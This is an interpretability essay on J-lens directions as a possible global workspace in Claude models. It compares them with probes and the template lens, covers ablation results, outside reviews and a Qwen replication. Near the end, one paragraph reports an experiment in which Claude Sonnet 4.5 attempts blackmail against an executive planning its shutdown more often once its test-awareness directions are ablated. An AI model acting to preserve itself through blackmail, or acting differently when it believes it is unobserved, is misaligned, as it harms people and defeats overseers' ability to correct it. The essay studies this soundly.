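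The experimenters also compared J-lens directions with representational ones. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each resulting direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. The remainder, which held most of the variance, therefore affected these answers mainly through the J-space.

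The remainder could still matter for other tasks. In another experiment, researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the question that followed. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and could tell when a French sentence interrupted the passage. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens readouts for all these tasks, so the readouts did not show which tasks depended on it.

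Representational and causal methods can find different variables that share a name. When the experimenters told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readouts. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded to this instruction but responded strongly to real Python code. The probe seems to track which language the code is in, while the J-lens direction seems to track whether the model is using the concept of Python, so neither is simply a worse measurement of the same variable.

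### What stays intact after ablation

To test what the J-space does more generally, the experimenters removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was about to output. Removing directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to almost zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Scores for summaries, translations and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

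Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, lists fluent speech and recall of simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. This slightly overstates how independent factual recall is of the J-space, because ablating it also substantially reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions the model must answer without being given options. The model kept its ability to choose a correct answer from a list more reliably than its ability to produce one.

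### Are J-lens directions privileged?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that J-lens directions have a special role partly because the model's MLPs amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions. However, the definition makes some extra amplification likely. If w is the row of W_U for a token, its J-lens direction is

Jᵀw = Σ_i σ_i (u_i·w) v_i,

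where the σ_i are the singular values of J_ℓ, and u_i and v_i are its left and right singular vectors. The direction gives extra weight to whatever the Jacobian amplifies most.

Suppose that J sends (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y), and that w gives equal weight to the two outputs. The J-lens direction is then (0.99, 0.16), which J amplifies by 2.96, compared with about 2.15 for a typical random direction. The difference doesn't depend on what the outputs mean. The paper measures amplification by a single MLP, so the bias may be smaller there. A fairer control would multiply Jᵀ by random vectors instead of the rows for real tokens.

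The paper also compares the J-lens with the tuned lens, a linear map that predicts the model's output from its activations without measuring effects. The tuned lens was better at predicting the next token but worse at revealing intermediate steps. For a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On multi-step questions, ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating tuned-lens directions.

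Another method in the same paper, the template lens, finds directions without using interventions or gradients. It averages activations at the end of passages that lead up to a particular word, subtracts the average for other words, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. On concepts with single-token names, its readouts and swaps worked about as well as those of the J-lens, which weakens the apparent case for a causal definition. The template lens also worked on longer names. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the names could not do.

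A mathematical result called Stein's lemma helps explain why the two methods can agree. If activations x have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g(x) is the probability of a word, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

The left side is an average causal effect, similar to what the J-lens measures. The right side uses only ordinary activations and outputs, as the template lens does.

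The equation assumes that g depends only on x, and the criteria can disagree when this is false. For example, suppose the output equals another variable, u, which always has the same value as x on ordinary inputs. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the right side of the equation is E[ux] = 1, but changing x alone has no effect on the output, so the true average effect of x is 0. Representational evidence can therefore give the right causal answer unless the network uses something else that varies with x, and a researcher has to intervene to find out whether it does.

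### Outside reviews and a replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments of the work by several outside experts whom Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that the paper applies to Claude, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They see the J-space as a close functional parallel, but doubt that it really holds about 25 separate concepts at a time, because several tokens can describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. A J-lens direction is therefore not necessarily one unit of the model's computation.

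Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence that the model has some kind of working memory convincing. But he doesn't consider the J-lens a "canonical" way to access it, since SAEs and probes might reach the same variables and many concepts have no single-token name. He expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. This fits the test in which a network favoured contrastive directions over their mixtures but did not favour J-lens directions over theirs.

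Nanda and two collaborators also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the Jacobian.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model has chosen | Weak but positive effect |
| Finding distinct ranges of layers | Similar pattern, but less clear |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual and misspelled prompts | Replicated |
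| Word associations | Low scores, but the reviewers count it as a success |
| Multi-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning rhymes and doing arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result on factual questions matters most here because the main evidence that an intermediate concept is a separate step in Claude was the difference between swapping intermediates and swapping answers. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic might be due to experimental mistakes or a weaker model. The replication supports the J-lens as a readout more than it supports the claim that its directions are the variables a model computes with.

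Nanda's team also found that the J-lens in Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, but ablating them had little effect. Nanda expects ablation to remove only part of a concept, since J-lens directions are approximate. But steering is the stronger intervention, and it could also have disrupted the model in a way unrelated to the tokens' normal role.

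He raises a similar doubt about an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Ablating J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of responses that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The ablation may have removed the model's recognition of the test or only stopped it from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. Banning the words from the output without changing the activations would help distinguish these explanations.

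### Does combining the criteria help?

Combining representational and causal criteria generally works better than using either alone, but the evidence is limited. Most of these studies measure success by whether an intervention changes the output, so we would expect adding causal information to help. It is more informative that representational information also improved a causal ranking. In the truth-probe experiment, the latents with the highest gradients changed 5.4% of answers, while those also aligned with the probe changed 12.1%. Gradient SAEs also steered better than ordinary ones.

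Representational and causal evidence must concern the same component of a direction, but in a parasite feature they concern different ones. Splitting a direction and testing its parts separately, as the J-lens experiments did, is therefore more informative than testing the whole direction twice.

The tests should also cover several tasks, because a decodable direction with no effect on one task may still be used in another. The "green" latent had no effect on what the model said about the colour of grass but did affect hex codes, and the "Spanish" direction mattered for naming the language but not for continuing the text.
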